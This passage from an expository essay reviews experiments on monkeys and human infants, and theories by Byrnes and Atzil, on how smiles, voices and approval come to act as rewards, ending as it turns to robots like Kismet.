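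After the films, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or silk flowers to get a treat. Both groups had done this without hesitation before the films. Now the snake group took much longer and showed more signs of fear, while the flower group reached as quickly as before.

A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, and this time every observer saw both. For one group, the filmed monkey panicked at the crocodile and stayed calm with the rabbit. For the other group, the reactions were reversed. The first group came to fear the crocodile, while the second came to fear neither toy and was a little calmer around the rabbit than before. Both groups had watched the same amount of panic, which rules out the explanation that the films made monkeys jumpy in general and that jumpy monkeys avoid reptiles.

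In a separate experiment, the monkeys learned about flowers on a screen roughly as fast as about snakes when the pictures signalled food, so they weren't ignoring the flowers. The learning speed α in the clicker's rule seems to depend on the combination of object and outcome. If the model's fear has a value of −1 and α is 0.2 for snakes, three scenes would bring the snake's value to about −0.49. The flowers' value would hardly change if their α were close to zero, however frightened the model looked. When food follows instead, α is similar for both.

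Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, attribute this selectiveness to an evolved "fear module", a brain system that responds automatically to things that endangered our ancestors and is largely beyond conscious control. The explanation is reasonable for snakes, since India, where rhesus monkeys evolved, has plenty of venomous ones. It is weaker for crocodiles, because Cook and Mineka admit they have very little direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on rhesus monkeys. They suggest that a fear of snakes might have spread to things that look similar. They also couldn't say which features of a rubber toy mark it as dangerous to an animal that has never seen the real thing. The dozen or so monkeys tested showed no significant fear of flowers, but this doesn't rule out that more training could produce it.

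Still, unlike the clicker experiments, the tapes show that an observer can detect a teacher's expression and respond to it with the right sign, yet fail to learn the lesson. It fails because it isn't disposed to connect that kind of expression with that kind of object.

### Threat and disapproval

A teacher who frowns at a robot for putting a cup on the floor is judging that action. The model monkeys in Cook and Mineka's films were afraid of a snake, whatever the observer was doing, and the observer learned about snakes rather than about its own conduct.

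Sackett's lever experiment comes closer, because the threatening face followed something the infant had done. If the infants touched the lever less because it brought up that face, then the face worked as a punishment, and it could do so without the infants understanding what the pictured monkey thought of the lever. They may instead have been too frightened to go near it. A built-in dislike of threatening faces would be enough to discourage many actions in this way, but the learner would still have to work out which action caused the threat. If an adult threatens an infant beside a piece of fruit, the infant could learn to leave fruit alone, to avoid that adult, or to wait until the adult has gone. The last may be the most accurate reading, because rhesus monkeys often use the threat face to assert dominance and to keep control of food and other resources.

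Evidence about approval is even harder to find in these experiments. Sackett's monkeys were attracted to pictures of infants, but those pictures didn't show approval. Lip-smacking would be a better candidate. *Delayed Imitation of Lipsmacking Gestures by Infant Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)* tested whether 60 infants separated from their mothers on the day of birth would copy the gesture, but an infant can copy a gesture without finding it rewarding. To test for approval, an experimenter would have to smack her lips after one of two equally easy actions and see whether an infant that had never met a friendly monkey came to prefer that action.

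## Human infants, smiles and tones of voice

Psychologists cannot raise a baby without smiles to find out how it interprets its first one. They can only test babies young, so it matters a great deal how much experience of people each group of infants already had.

### The first days

Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues tested babies within about an hour of birth. They moved a drawing slowly across each baby's view and measured how far the baby turned to follow it. The babies followed a simple drawing of a face further than one with the same features scrambled. Babies that young have had almost no chance to learn about faces. Johnson and Morton proposed that babies are born with a rough template for faces, little more than two blobs above a third, which keeps faces in view while the baby learns them in detail. But a smile and a scowl fit this template equally well, so it can't determine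 whether either one is a positive or negative reward.

In *The perception of facial expressions in newborns*, Farroni, Menon and colleagues (2007) found no evidence in two experiments that newborns could tell a fearful face from a neutral one or preferred either. In a third experiment, newborns looked longer at a happy face than at a fearful one. These babies were a few days old and had probably seen mostly smiling faces, and Farroni and colleagues raise the possibility that the preference came from those few days of experience. *Dynamic facial expressions of emotions are discriminated at birth* reports that newborns can tell moving expressions apart, but this does not show that they prefer one expression to another.

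Looking time is a poor measure of liking. According to *Are 6-month-old human infants able to transfer emotional information (happy or angry)*, the preference for happy faces generally lasts until about five months and then declines. In the second half of the first year, infants start to look longer at negative expressions, such as fear. They probably do so because a frightened face is unusual or might be informative, not because they like seeing it. A newborn's longer look at a happy face could also have a cause other than liking.

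The details of these preferences also suggest that experience matters. At three and a half months, infants prefer happy faces only if the faces are female, perhaps because they have seen more of women. *The Relationship between Crawling and Emotion Discrimination in 9- to 10-Month-Old Infants* considers whether crawling makes infants more interested in fearful faces, since it changes how they and their caregivers interact. (A baby that can reach the stairs presumably sees more alarmed faces than one that can't.)

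It isn't even clear that infants of this age respond to the emotion. *Affect perception in infants*, a note to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, points out that infants of four to eight months can tell smiling faces from scowling ones but seem to do it by looking at the teeth. The experiment on dogs addressed this problem by testing the dogs on the half of the face they hadn't been trained on.

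Even a newborn's response to tone of voice may also be learned, because babies can hear before they are born. In one experiment, newborns with English-speaking mothers responded differently to different emotional tones in English speech but not in Spanish, and newborns with Spanish-speaking mothers showed no clear difference when they listened to English. The researchers inferred that the babies had learned something in the womb. A foetus could hear its mother's tone of voice while feeling changes in her body, a pairing much like the click and the sausage.

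### Answering a baby's sounds

A better test of whether something is a reward is whether a baby will do more of something else to get it. Harriet Rheingold, Jacob Gewirtz and Helen Ross tried this in 1959 with 21 institutionalized infants about three months old. For two days an experimenter leaned over the crib with a blank face and counted the sounds the baby made. For the next two days she answered the baby's sounds with a smile, a clucking noise and a light touch on the stomach. The infants made more sounds on those days, and fewer again when she went back to the blank face. They had presumably seen smiles before, since adults had cared for them for three months.

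A more serious weakness of the experiment is that a smiling, clucking adult is exciting, and an excited baby makes more noise. If that was all that happened, the babies would have become noisier even if the experimenter had smiled at random.

Later researchers separated the two explanations with a *yoked control*, in which one infant gets the same treatment as another but not in response to its own behaviour. Suppose Anna's mother smiles at her 40 times in ten minutes, each time just after Anna makes a sound. The experimenter notes the times and cues Ben's mother to smile at the same moments, whatever Ben is doing. If smiles simply excite babies, both should babble more, but if a smile rewards the sound before it, only Anna should.

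Goldstein, King and West (2003), in *Social interaction shapes babbling*, used this design with infants of about eight months, 30 of them according to Science News' *Babble Rousers*. Half the mothers responded to their baby's sounds by smiling, moving closer and touching the baby, without speaking. The others did the same things when cued through headphones, usually not just after a sound. Infants whose mothers answered their sounds babbled more than the control infants, and their babbling became more mature within minutes. Excitement alone can't explain this, because both groups got the same kinds of attention. Sturdy and Nicoladis (2017), in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, present it as a clear case of ordinary reinforcement, the same process by which a dog learns to open a bread box.

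But it isn't clear what the reinforcer was. The mothers touched their babies as well as smiling at them, and touch might be rewarding without any learning, as petting may be for dogs. Babies may also like getting a response, whatever it is. In *Did I just do that?*, infants of six and a half months learned within five minutes that their sounds controlled a display on a screen. Goldstein's group later put more than 60 infants of seven and eight months in a playroom with either a stranger or a toy car. According to The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning*, the car responded to some infants' babbling by rolling forward and playing a vowel sound, while for others it did so on a schedule unrelated to their babbling. When the car or stranger stopped responding, all the groups became more vocal, and the infants whose car had responded to their babbling became the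 most vocal.

That looks like the burst of extra effort that animals make when food stops coming, so the infants had probably learned that their sounds controlled the car. If infants will work to get a response from a toy car, which can't approve of anything, then working to get one from their mother doesn't show that they took her smile as approval, or even that they liked it.

An experimenter could separate these possibilities by having some mothers frown after each sound. If frowns increased babbling as much as smiles did, the babies would be working for any response, friendly or not. If frowns reduced babbling while smiles increased it, the babies would be treating smiles as reward and frowns as punishment. The experiments described here used only friendly or neutral responses, so they can't tell us which is true.

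By nine and a half months, infants can also learn more from a mother's response than whether it is positive or negative. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning (2008)*, mothers spoke to their infants either in response to babbling or at other times. Infants who heard this speech in response to their babbling quickly picked up sound patterns from it. Turing complained that reward and punishment carry too little information to teach much by themselves, but these responses also gave the infants an example to copy.

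### Praise in languages the baby doesn't know

Anne Fernald's experiments with five-month-olds did include disapproval. People in many cultures speak to babies in a higher voice than usual, with exaggerated rises and falls and longer pauses, which psychologists call *infant-directed speech*. Researchers have described it in languages including German, Mandarin, Xhosa, Italian, French, Japanese and English (Werker, Pegg and McLeod, 1994). Its melody depends on what the speaker wants. Approving speech tends to be high and to swing up and down in pitch, while comforting speech is lower and tends to fall in pitch.

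In *Approval and disapproval (1993)*, Fernald played recordings of approval and prohibition to 120 infants over five experiments. The infants heard infant-directed speech in English, nonsense English and three unfamiliar languages (German, Italian and Japanese). They also heard English as adults speak it to each other. Fernald measured how long the infants looked towards the sound and whether their faces showed positive or negative feeling.

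Looking times didn't differ consistently, although Werker and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which four-month-olds looked longer for approving voices. But the infants smiled more at approval, and when they looked unhappy, it was more likely to be after a prohibition. These differences in expression were small. They appeared in German, Italian, nonsense English and real English, but not in Japanese or in English spoken in the adult style.

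This is better evidence about sign than a newborn's gaze is. A smile at an approving voice suggests that the infant found the sound pleasant, and the nonsense and foreign recordings rule out the possibility that the infants understood the words. (The experiment didn't test whether an approving voice would make an infant repeat what it had just done.)

One explanation is that the melody itself has a built-in sign. Trainor and Desjardins (2002) point out that across animal species, low-pitched calls tend to signal aggression and high-pitched calls friendliness. If infants inherit a response to that difference, a high, swooping "good!" could please a baby in any language that uses the same melody. The sign would then be attached to a simple feature of the sound, much as a built-in dislike of staring eyes might explain why Sackett's isolated monkeys feared threatening faces.

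But these infants had heard five months of English. An infant who has learned that a certain melody in English comes with smiles, play and being picked up would also respond to the same melody in German or Italian, just as a dog trained with one clicker responds to a slightly different one.

The failure in Japanese fits both explanations. The Japanese recordings may have differed too much from the melody the infants had learned, or they may have had too little of whatever acoustic feature sets off an inborn response. Campos (1982), in *Human Emotions*, writes that Japanese mothers appear to express fear, anger and concern to their children more by voice than by face. If that is right, the failure can't be because Japanese mothers don't use their voices for this purpose. Playing the same recordings to Japanese infants would be a useful comparison. If they smiled at the approvals and the English-learning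 infants didn't, experience of Japanese would have made the difference.

### The visual cliff

By twelve months, infants use an adult's expression to decide what to do about something else. James Sorce, Joseph Campos and colleagues demonstrated this in 1985 with a *visual cliff*, a table with a sheet of safety glass over an apparent drop of about 30 centimetres. The mother stood on the far side with an attractive toy in front of her, and the baby crawled towards her. When the baby reached the edge, the mother put on a particular expression and held it, without speaking or gesturing.

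Of the infants whose mothers looked joyful, 74 per cent crossed, as did 73 per cent of those whose mothers looked interested. About 33 per cent crossed when their mothers looked sad, about one in ten when they looked angry, and none when they looked afraid. Campos thought sadness may have confused the infants, since it has little bearing on whether to cross a gap.

Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, doubt that the result is as clear as it looks. Of the 17 infants who saw fear, 11 went over the edge before retreating, and would have fallen without the glass. About 40 per cent of the infants tested didn't finish, perhaps because a mother's frozen face is upsetting in itself. Researchers also disagree about whether the infants consulted their mothers. Campos wrote that almost all of them looked at their mother's face, but Karasik and colleagues say that most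 did not look before crossing.

When researchers reduced the visual cliff's drop to a few centimetres, nearly three-quarters of the infants didn't look at their caregiver at all, and those who looked and saw fear crossed anyway, according to I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*. A fearful face therefore doesn't automatically stop infants, who seem to combine it with what they can see for themselves.

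Suppose an infant treats its mother's smile as multiplying the odds that a slope is safe by four, and her frown as dividing them by four. If the slope looks equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a smile makes the odds four to one that it is safe, and a frown makes them four to one that it is dangerous. If the odds look fifty to one against its being safe, a smile only improves them to about twelve to one against, so the infant should still stay put. Karasik and colleagues recount that eighteen-month-olds who could walk well acted somewhat like this on adjustable slopes. They followed their mothers' advice at the steepest slope they could just manage and ignored it on slopes that were obviously safe or dangerous. When experimenters put them in slippery Teflon-soled shoes, they began to follow advice on shallow slopes too.

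Infants who had only just learned to walk did much worse. On a slope of 50 degrees, far too steep for them, they walked over the edge in 75 per cent of trials when their mothers encouraged them and in more than half when their mothers told them not to. Discouragement made some difference, so they had presumably got its sign right, but it often wasn't enough to stop them.

Like the fear of the monkeys that panicked near snakes, the mother's fear in these experiments is a judgement of the drop, and only indirectly of her baby. Campos imagines a case closer to disapproval, in which an infant reaches for a poisonous plant and hears its caregiver gasp and scream. The infant can connect the reaction with its own reach and learn to leave the plant alone without ever getting ill from it.

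This kind of learning seems to develop around the end of the first year. *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* cites an experiment in which infants watched videos of an actor reacting to objects, then got the objects to play with. Twelve-month-olds avoided an object that the actor had reacted to negatively, but ten-month-olds didn't. In the paper's own results, the emotion in people's movements affected only where twelve-month-olds looked, not what they handled.

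*Determining the Function of Social Referencing* describes a long-running argument over whether infants who look up at an adult want information or comfort. A baby at the edge of a drop might look to its mother because it is uneasy, and find her smile soothing. It would then cross when she smiled, because it felt calmer, and stop when she looked frightened, without taking either expression as information about the drop. On this account, the smile must still have a positive value for the baby, but the baby needs to understand much less.

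### How much could a baby have learned by then?

The clicker formula gives a rough idea of how much a baby could learn before these tests. Suppose a baby sees a smile just before something pleasant, such as milk or being picked up, 20 times a day, and its learning speed α is only 0.01, a twentieth of the dog's. If the pleasant event has a value of 1, the smile is worth about 0.33 after two days and practically 1 after five months, or 3,000 pairings. The numbers are invented, but an infant would have to learn extremely slowly not to pick up the smile's value in five months.

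A response that appears late isn't necessarily learned either, because an inborn response can take time to mature, as the fear of threatening faces may have done in Sackett's monkeys. Human infants might likewise start to respond to an angry voice, or to heed a fearful face, once some part of the brain has matured.

Researchers can also compare families that differ naturally. *Infants’ sensitivity to emotional expressions in actions* examines how parents' expressiveness and infants' own movement experience contribute to this sensitivity. A link between expressive parents and responsive infants would suggest, but couldn't show, that the infants had learned their responses. The link could also be genetic, so adopted infants would make a better comparison.

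Evolution may also have shaped how babies learn to respond to approval, rather than the response itself. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, argues that approval and disapproval are a low-risk way to learn, since a scolding harms a child far less than a poisonous mushroom. Disapproval also comes immediately, whereas a farmer may wait a year to see a crop fail and still not know why. The paper proposes that people become responsive to approval through general learning processes in the right social surroundings, and that natural selection can act on that whole process. In that case a baby would inherit a set of needs and a way of learning that almost always lead it to conclude that smiles are good, rather than inheriting that knowledge directly.

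The paper adds that responding to approval benefits the learner only if the people who approve have interests somewhat like the learner's. A farmer has little reason to teach his own child bad farming, but a stranger might have one, so a child who valued everyone's smiles equally would be easy to exploit.

### Does a smile mean the same thing everywhere?

If a positive response to smiles is innate, smiles should be a fairly reliable sign of something good. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought they weren't. Campos recalls reports that people in China smiled at funerals, which led the psychologist Otto Klineberg to argue in 1940 that emotional expressions are socially learned. Paul Ekman and others later showed photographs of faces to people in several cultures, including some with almost no contact with the Western world. All the groups matched the faces to emotions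 very accurately, and Ekman concluded that a few basic emotions, such as joy, anger and fear, have universal expressions.

Campos also concluded that universal expressions must be innate. That doesn't follow, because people everywhere could learn the same thing from the same circumstances. If mothers in every society smile while they feed and cuddle their babies, babies in every society can learn that smiles are good. And even if people are born with a tendency to smile when they are happy, babies could still have to learn what a smile means on someone else's face.

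Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, dispute the universality too. They reviewed the evidence on facial expressions and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but far from always. How people express an emotion varies with culture, situation and person. The same expression can also accompany different emotions or none, as when somebody scowls in concentration.

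Part of this dispute arises because the two sides address different questions. Ekman's judges agreed about what emotion a posed face stands for. Barrett and colleagues ask how often people make that face when they feel the emotion, and how often they make it when they don't. For example, in a place where people mostly smile out of politeness, everyone might still recognise a picture of a smile as happy.

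Whether a learner can rely on a fixed rule that smiles are good depends on the answer to Barrett's question, though the rule can tolerate considerable inconsistency. For example, a program might add 1 to its reward whenever its teacher smiles. One teacher smiles after 70 per cent of the actions she approves of and, because she likes to console, after 30 per cent of those she disapproves of. The program receives an average reward of 0.7 for approved actions and 0.3 for the rest, so it learns to do what she wants. Another teacher rarely smiles when she is satisfied but often smiles with embarrassment when things go wrong. She smiles after 20 per cent of approved actions and 50 per cent of disapproved ones. With her, the same program learns to do what she dislikes, and more training makes it do so more reliably.

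The rule gives the right sign whenever a teacher is more likely to smile after an action she approves of than after one she disapproves of. Barrett and colleagues found that people smile when happy more often than chance, which suggests that this condition usually holds. But an average across people may not apply to a particular teacher, and a teacher may be happy about something other than what the learner did.

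A baby could cope with an unusual caregiver if any built-in liking for smiles were weak enough for experience to override. It can also learn from its own hunger and discomfort, so if its mother's embarrassed smile regularly came before something unpleasant, the smile would lose value. The program can't make this correction because the smile is its only reward.

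## Two accounts of how approval becomes rewarding in the brain

The experiments with infants show roughly when babies start to respond to approval, but not how a baby's brain turns a smile into a reward. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes that people inherit brain circuits that react specifically to other people and how they seem to feel. Shir Atzil of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and three colleagues, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, argued in 2018 that babies don't need such circuits, because whoever feeds and soothes them becomes rewarding by association.

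Both theories assume that babies have to learn nearly everything they know about people, including what a smile is. They differ on what a brain must start with for that learning to make babies like approval.

### Concepts without labels

Byrnes presents his theory in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), an essay he later released as a preprint (last updated May 2026). He divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, starts with more or less random connections and learns about the world from experience. The other consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify the circuits in detail. These "steering" circuits send built-in rewards, such as the reward for eating when hungry.

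Suppose a colleague mentions that your boss was impressed by your talk, and you feel pleased. On this theory, the reward comes from the steering circuits, which contain nothing that represents a boss or a talk. The cortex does represent them, but only as unlabeled patterns of activity. Byrnes compares its contents to a huge list of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184".

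Genes can't connect the neurons that represent your boss to a reward, because which neurons those are depends on your life. Saying that learning makes the connection doesn't help much, since a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when it is right. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*, a term that an Asterisk essay about his work traces to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A learned concept of a smile poses the same problem.

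### A crude detector as a teacher

The superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, itself detects simple patterns of shape and movement before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Byrnes thinks that such detectors set off innate reactions to things like spiders. They make mistakes. For example, a spider detector may respond to a centipede and miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still. He proposes similar detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking.

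A crude detector can train a better one. Byrnes illustrated this in 2022 with goslings, which follow whatever suitable object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The object is nearly always their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. In his sketch, a detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything vaguely mother-like, and each response trains a *predictor* in the learning part of the brain to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. The predictor picks up details that the detector can't distinguish. When the period ends, the training stops, and the gosling keeps following that particular object. Byrnes offered this as an exercise in thinking about the brain and doesn't claim to know that geese work this way.

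In people, the same arrangement would let an innate reaction spread to things that no brainstem detector can recognise. The spider detector trains a predictor, which learns to respond to cobwebs, to the word "spider", and to a friend's warning that there is one behind you. The predictor can then trigger the reaction without the detector. *Social drives 1* (2025), a later essay by Byrnes, explains that this is necessary because, if only the detector could produce the bad feeling, closing your eyes would stop it while the spider was still there.

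The predictor also has to learn about the right thing. If you are daydreaming about a holiday when a spider runs across the floor, the predictor might learn to sound the alarm at thoughts of holidays. Byrnes's answer is *involuntary attention*, in which the detector first forces your attention onto the spider, so that you are thinking about the spider during the training.

A reader objected that this isn't selective enough, since you don't become afraid of exercise bikes when a spider drops onto one in a dark basement. Byrnes more or less accepted the implication, replying that you do learn a slight unease about exercise bikes, usually too slight to notice. It would grow if spiders jumped out of five different bikes and fade if later bikes proved harmless. That is consistent, but a fear too weak to notice is also hard to test for. Cook and Mineka's videotape experiments are a more serious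 problem. Their monkeys paid attention to flowers while another monkey seemed to panic at them, but still didn't learn to fear flowers, so attention at the right moment doesn't seem to be enough, at least for fear.

### Learning hands and gaze from movement

A computer model had already shown that a program can learn to recognise something much more complicated from one simple built-in cue. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, gave a program ordinary videos of people moving about and handling things. They didn't label the hands, but the program could detect what they call a *mover event*, in which a moving patch of the image reaches something still and sets it moving.

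In such videos, what moves a cup is usually a hand, so each mover event gave the program an image patch that probably contained a hand. The program learned what these patches looked like and what tended to surround them, and could then find hands in still pictures. It found them mainly in scenes of people handling objects, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's slides from a lecture by Ullman.

The program used the same events to learn where people were looking, since people tend to look at what they are reaching for. At the start of each event, it saved an image of the person's face and recorded the direction from the face to the point of contact. After enough examples, it could estimate the direction of gaze from a new face. The research centre CBMM lists a test on 700 images of eight people, in which the training left out the person being tested. The Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases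 to Complex Visual Concepts* reports that the program's accuracy approached that of adults under similar conditions, though the program relied mostly on the direction of the head.

This is good evidence that Byrnes's idea of a crude teacher can work, since the finished program recognised hands that the mover detector would have missed. Bownds (2012), summarising the paper, adds that even the most powerful general learning models of the time didn't learn about hands by themselves. But the program didn't learn everything from movement, because the researchers also gave it a ready-made face detector for the gaze task. It also had nothing to do with reward, since it learned where a person was looking but not whether she liked what she saw.

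The mover cue isn't specifically social either, so somebody who rejects built-in social circuits could accept it. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* supports a similarly modest view of gaze following. Infants followed gaze with different accuracy in the horizontal and vertical directions, as work with a robot had predicted. Theories in which infants already understand that people share attention don't predict this difference, and the paper concludes that a simple learning mechanism with well-structured input may be enough.

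### Using one's own pleasure to read a smile

To react to approval, the steering circuits need information about how somebody else feels. Byrnes proposes that they get it from a predictor that originally learned about the baby's own feelings.

A baby can feel its own pleasure, and its cortex gradually forms a concept of pleasure. A predictor learns that whenever this concept is active, the steering circuits are producing actual pleasure. The baby also learns that pleasure goes with smiling. Later it sees its mother smile. Its face detector draws attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from the baby's own body. Her smile activates the baby's concept of a smile, which activates its concept of pleasure, and the predictor responds. Because the face detector has just fired, the steering circuits process the response as a signal of her pleasure rather than the baby's. Byrnes thinks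 this requires only a learned association, without any effort to imagine being her.

The predictor would normally unlearn this response, because her smile doesn't mean that the baby has just been fed or tickled. A click loses its value in the same way when it no longer brings food. Byrnes therefore adds a switch that sets the learning speed to zero whenever the baby's attention isn't on its own body, so the predictor still responds to other people's feelings but learns only from the baby's own.

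This gives the learner a way to rule out the reversed reading. In the example of the cups, the robot couldn't determine the teacher's habit of expression, f, because it never observed her evaluations. A baby can feel its own pleasure, so it can learn its own habit of expression and assume that other people's habits are similar. The assumption could mislead a baby whose mother smiles mainly from embarrassment.

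The account is weakest in explaining how the baby links the smile it feels on its own face to the smile it sees on someone else's. Adults often smile back at a smiling baby, which would let the baby pair the two, but then it depends on a helpful caregiver here too. Byrnes says only that we notice ourselves smiling when we are pleased, or learn the connection in some other way.

One reader suggested that a built-in response to facial expressions would be a simpler explanation. Byrnes doubts that such responses are the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That shows that people can develop these intuitions without seeing smiles, but sighted people could still have an inborn response to smiles, and blind people could have one to tones of voice. Byrnes allows that other animals may have built-in responses of this kind. Rats will help other rats, and he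 suggests that a contented squeak might be innately rewarding to a rat that hears it.

The same reader doubted that thinking "she's happy" has enough in common with being happy for the predictor to respond to both. Byrnes compared it to juggling. Thinking that I am juggling differs from thinking that you are, but both thoughts use the concept of juggling, which is how we can apply the same word to both. The comparison makes it plausible that we use one concept for our own pleasure and other people's. It doesn't show that the brain has a predictor attached to that concept, with a switch that protects it from unlearning. Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his theory than about the detectors.

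### Friend or enemy

Knowing that someone is pleased can be rewarding or unpleasant. In Byrnes's theory, this depends on an innate variable that is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and her displeasure is unpleasant, while both effects reverse for an enemy. Byrnes adds that the reaction is stronger when the encounter feels important. For example, a neighbour and a boss may both be friends, but most people care more about how the boss reacts.

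A simplified version of this is

R = s × k × p

where R is the reward, s is how much seems to be at stake, k is the friend-or-enemy variable, and p is how pleased the other person seems. Byrnes doesn't give numbers, and he thinks that crossing from friend to enemy also changes behaviour in ways that a minus sign can't capture.

Maya finishes a piano piece and sees her friend Tom and her rival Ella smiling at her in the same way. She reads both smiles as pleasure, so p is 0.5 for each, and we can set s to 1. If k is 0.8 for Tom, his smile gives her a reward of 0.4. If k is −0.8 for Ella, the same smile gives her −0.4, and she may suspect that Ella is pleased by a mistake. If Ella scowled instead, p would be −0.5 and the reward would be +0.4. If Tom were also deciding who gets a scholarship and s rose to 2, his smile would give her a reward of 0.8.

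Maya reads both smiles correctly, and only her relationship with each person changes the sign of the reward. Likewise, a pupil who saw her teacher as an enemy could read every frown correctly and find it encouraging.

So far the equation covers pleasure of any kind, including Tom's pleasure at his dinner. Byrnes uses *approval reward* for the part that comes from other people's feelings about us. He doesn't think it needs a separate circuit. When Tom makes eye contact with Maya or says "hey" to get her attention, her detectors for other people respond especially strongly, and he is usually thinking about her at that moment. Many of her strongest rewards therefore arrive when somebody is pleased with her in particular, and she comes to want that. *Social drives 1* uses "sympathy reward" for the same kind of reaction to a friend's feelings when the friend isn't thinking about us.

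The theory can also explain why some people care a great deal about being admired but much less about whether others are happy. Somebody who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely to a face across the room would get most of her rewards when other people are thinking about her.

The friend-or-enemy variable is the least developed part of the theory. Byrnes suspects that many circuits affect it, and that one of them shifts it toward "friend" when good things happen around a person, such as when she brings food to somebody hungry. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons involved. He guesses that they form two groups that inhibit each other, by analogy with the neurons for hunger and fullness.

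Another reader asked how approval reward could lead people to punish others for harmless offences such as wearing the wrong clothes. Punishing someone for her clothes wins approval only if onlookers already see the punishment as a sign of good taste. Byrnes replied that anger starts with ordinary conflicts of interest. If two sisters must share one dinner and only one of them wants pizza, each is an obstacle to the other. People then learn that others get angry about things they care about, and can show anger to impress those who care about the same thing. The reader found this plausible but still wanted a fuller explanation of how the variable changes. Without one, the theory could fit almost any reaction to another person's smile, because one could always infer from the reaction whether that person had counted as a friend.

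### Food, warmth and a familiar face

Atzil and her colleagues start from the fact that a newborn can't feed itself, keep itself warm or reliably calm itself down. They use the term *allostasis* for how a body anticipates its needs and prepares to meet them, and they define a social animal as one that depends on others for this. Human caregivers feed a baby, hold it close and sing to it, and each of these brings its body closer to the state it needs. The baby doesn't have to learn to find that relief rewarding.

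The caregiver's face, voice and smell regularly come with the relief, so the baby learns to expect relief when it perceives them. Atzil's group describes this with an equation of the same form as the clicker's learning rule, except that new evidence changes an expectation less when the baby is already sure of it. The signals gradually combine into a concept that the group calls "mommy", though it can equally apply to a father or anyone else who provides the care.

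The theory explains more directly why a caregiver becomes rewarding than why her approval does. If relief has a value of 1 and follows 80 per cent of her smiles and 40 per cent of her frowns, pairing gives the smile a value of 0.8 and the frown 0.4. The baby prefers smiles but also likes frowns. For a frown to be unpleasant, something bad must follow it, or the baby must compare the frown's value with what it usually gets. A baby that normally expects 0.6 would find a smile 0.2 better than usual and a frown 0.2 worse.

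Atzil and her colleagues' main evidence from the brain is that the large networks adults use for social thinking overlap with those that regulate the body, and that newborns don't yet have these networks in their adult form. The main parts of one of them, the default mode network, begin to work together only at about six months. But these networks are mostly in the cortex, and Byrnes also expects a newborn's cortex to hold almost no knowledge. The social circuits he proposes are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so an immature cortex isn't evidence against them. Atzil and her colleagues acknowledge that an innate circuit might emerge only with experience.

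They also cite experiments in which rats born to inattentive mothers but raised by attentive ones became attentive mothers themselves. The swap makes it unlikely that the pups simply inherited the behaviour. The experiments show that care shapes social behaviour, but not whether it does so by association or by acting on built-in social circuits.

### What would separate the two accounts

Atzil's theory needs bodily rewards, a general ability to learn, and a body that can't look after itself. Byrnes's theory needs the first two and perhaps the third, and adds detectors for people, a way to redirect attention, a switch for learning, and the friend-or-enemy variable. The shorter list favours Atzil's theory, but evolution doesn't necessarily produce the simplest brain. Asterisk describes a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell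 types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has also identified hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant for mice and increase their interest in company afterwards. These findings make built-in social drives more plausible, but a mouse that dislikes being alone may not care whether other mice approve of it.

Newborns followed a face-like drawing within an hour of birth, before hardly anybody had fed or soothed them, which favours some kind of built-in face detector. Atzil's group disputes that newborns have any real social preference. Some researchers have reported responses to face-like patterns even before birth, but others have questioned their methods, as *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* points out. Even if newborns do prefer faces, that would support only the first step of Byrnes's theory.

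Neither association nor Byrnes's route easily explains why Sackett's isolated monkeys feared threat pictures. Byrnes's route relies on learning what other animals' expressions mean. These monkeys seem to have responded to an expression directly, and Byrnes thinks such direct responses are not the main explanation in people. But the monkeys at Harvard that were cared for by masked keepers didn't develop the usual interest in faces. This is expected if faces become interesting through experience, though a built-in detector might also fail to develop without faces to look at.

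The friend-or-enemy variable allows a more direct test. Two children could play on the same team in a game where everyone gets the same prize whoever wins, and the experimenter could then move one of them to the opposing team. If Byrnes is right, the other child should find the former teammate's smile less rewarding at once, before anything bad has followed it, much as salt became attractive to rats that lacked sodium. If a smile gets its value only from what it predicts, its value shouldn't change, because the prizes haven't. But children old enough to play have probably learned from other games that an opponent's smile predicts something bad for them, which could also make the smile less rewarding. One of Byrnes's readers proposed that children could learn the categories of friend and foe by noticing whether good or bad things happen around a person.

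Experiments on neurons could avoid this ambiguity. Byrnes suggests first finding a detector for other members of the species, such as the face detector, and then examining each group of cells that receives its signals. Researchers could silence a promising group in an animal and test whether friendly attention stops being rewarding while food and warmth remain so. If no such group exists, and the value of attention always rises and falls with the care that accompanies it, Atzil's explanation would be better. Asterisk's essay, though sympathetic to Byrnes, warns that without a better map of the brain, looking for these circuits would be "something of a fishing expedition".

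## Robots whose designers supplied the sign

An engineer decides whether a robot has a circuit that makes approval rewarding, so she doesn't have to search for one. Some engineers have fixed the robot's response to each tone of voice or expression in advance. Others have let a program learn what a person's face means, but supplied the sign of the reward through a button or money.

### A fixed response to each tone of voice

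Kismet was a robot head with movable ears, eyebrows and lips, built at MIT to look like a very young creature. Its designers chose this look because it encouraged people to use infant-directed speech, which makes approval and prohibition easier to tell apart.
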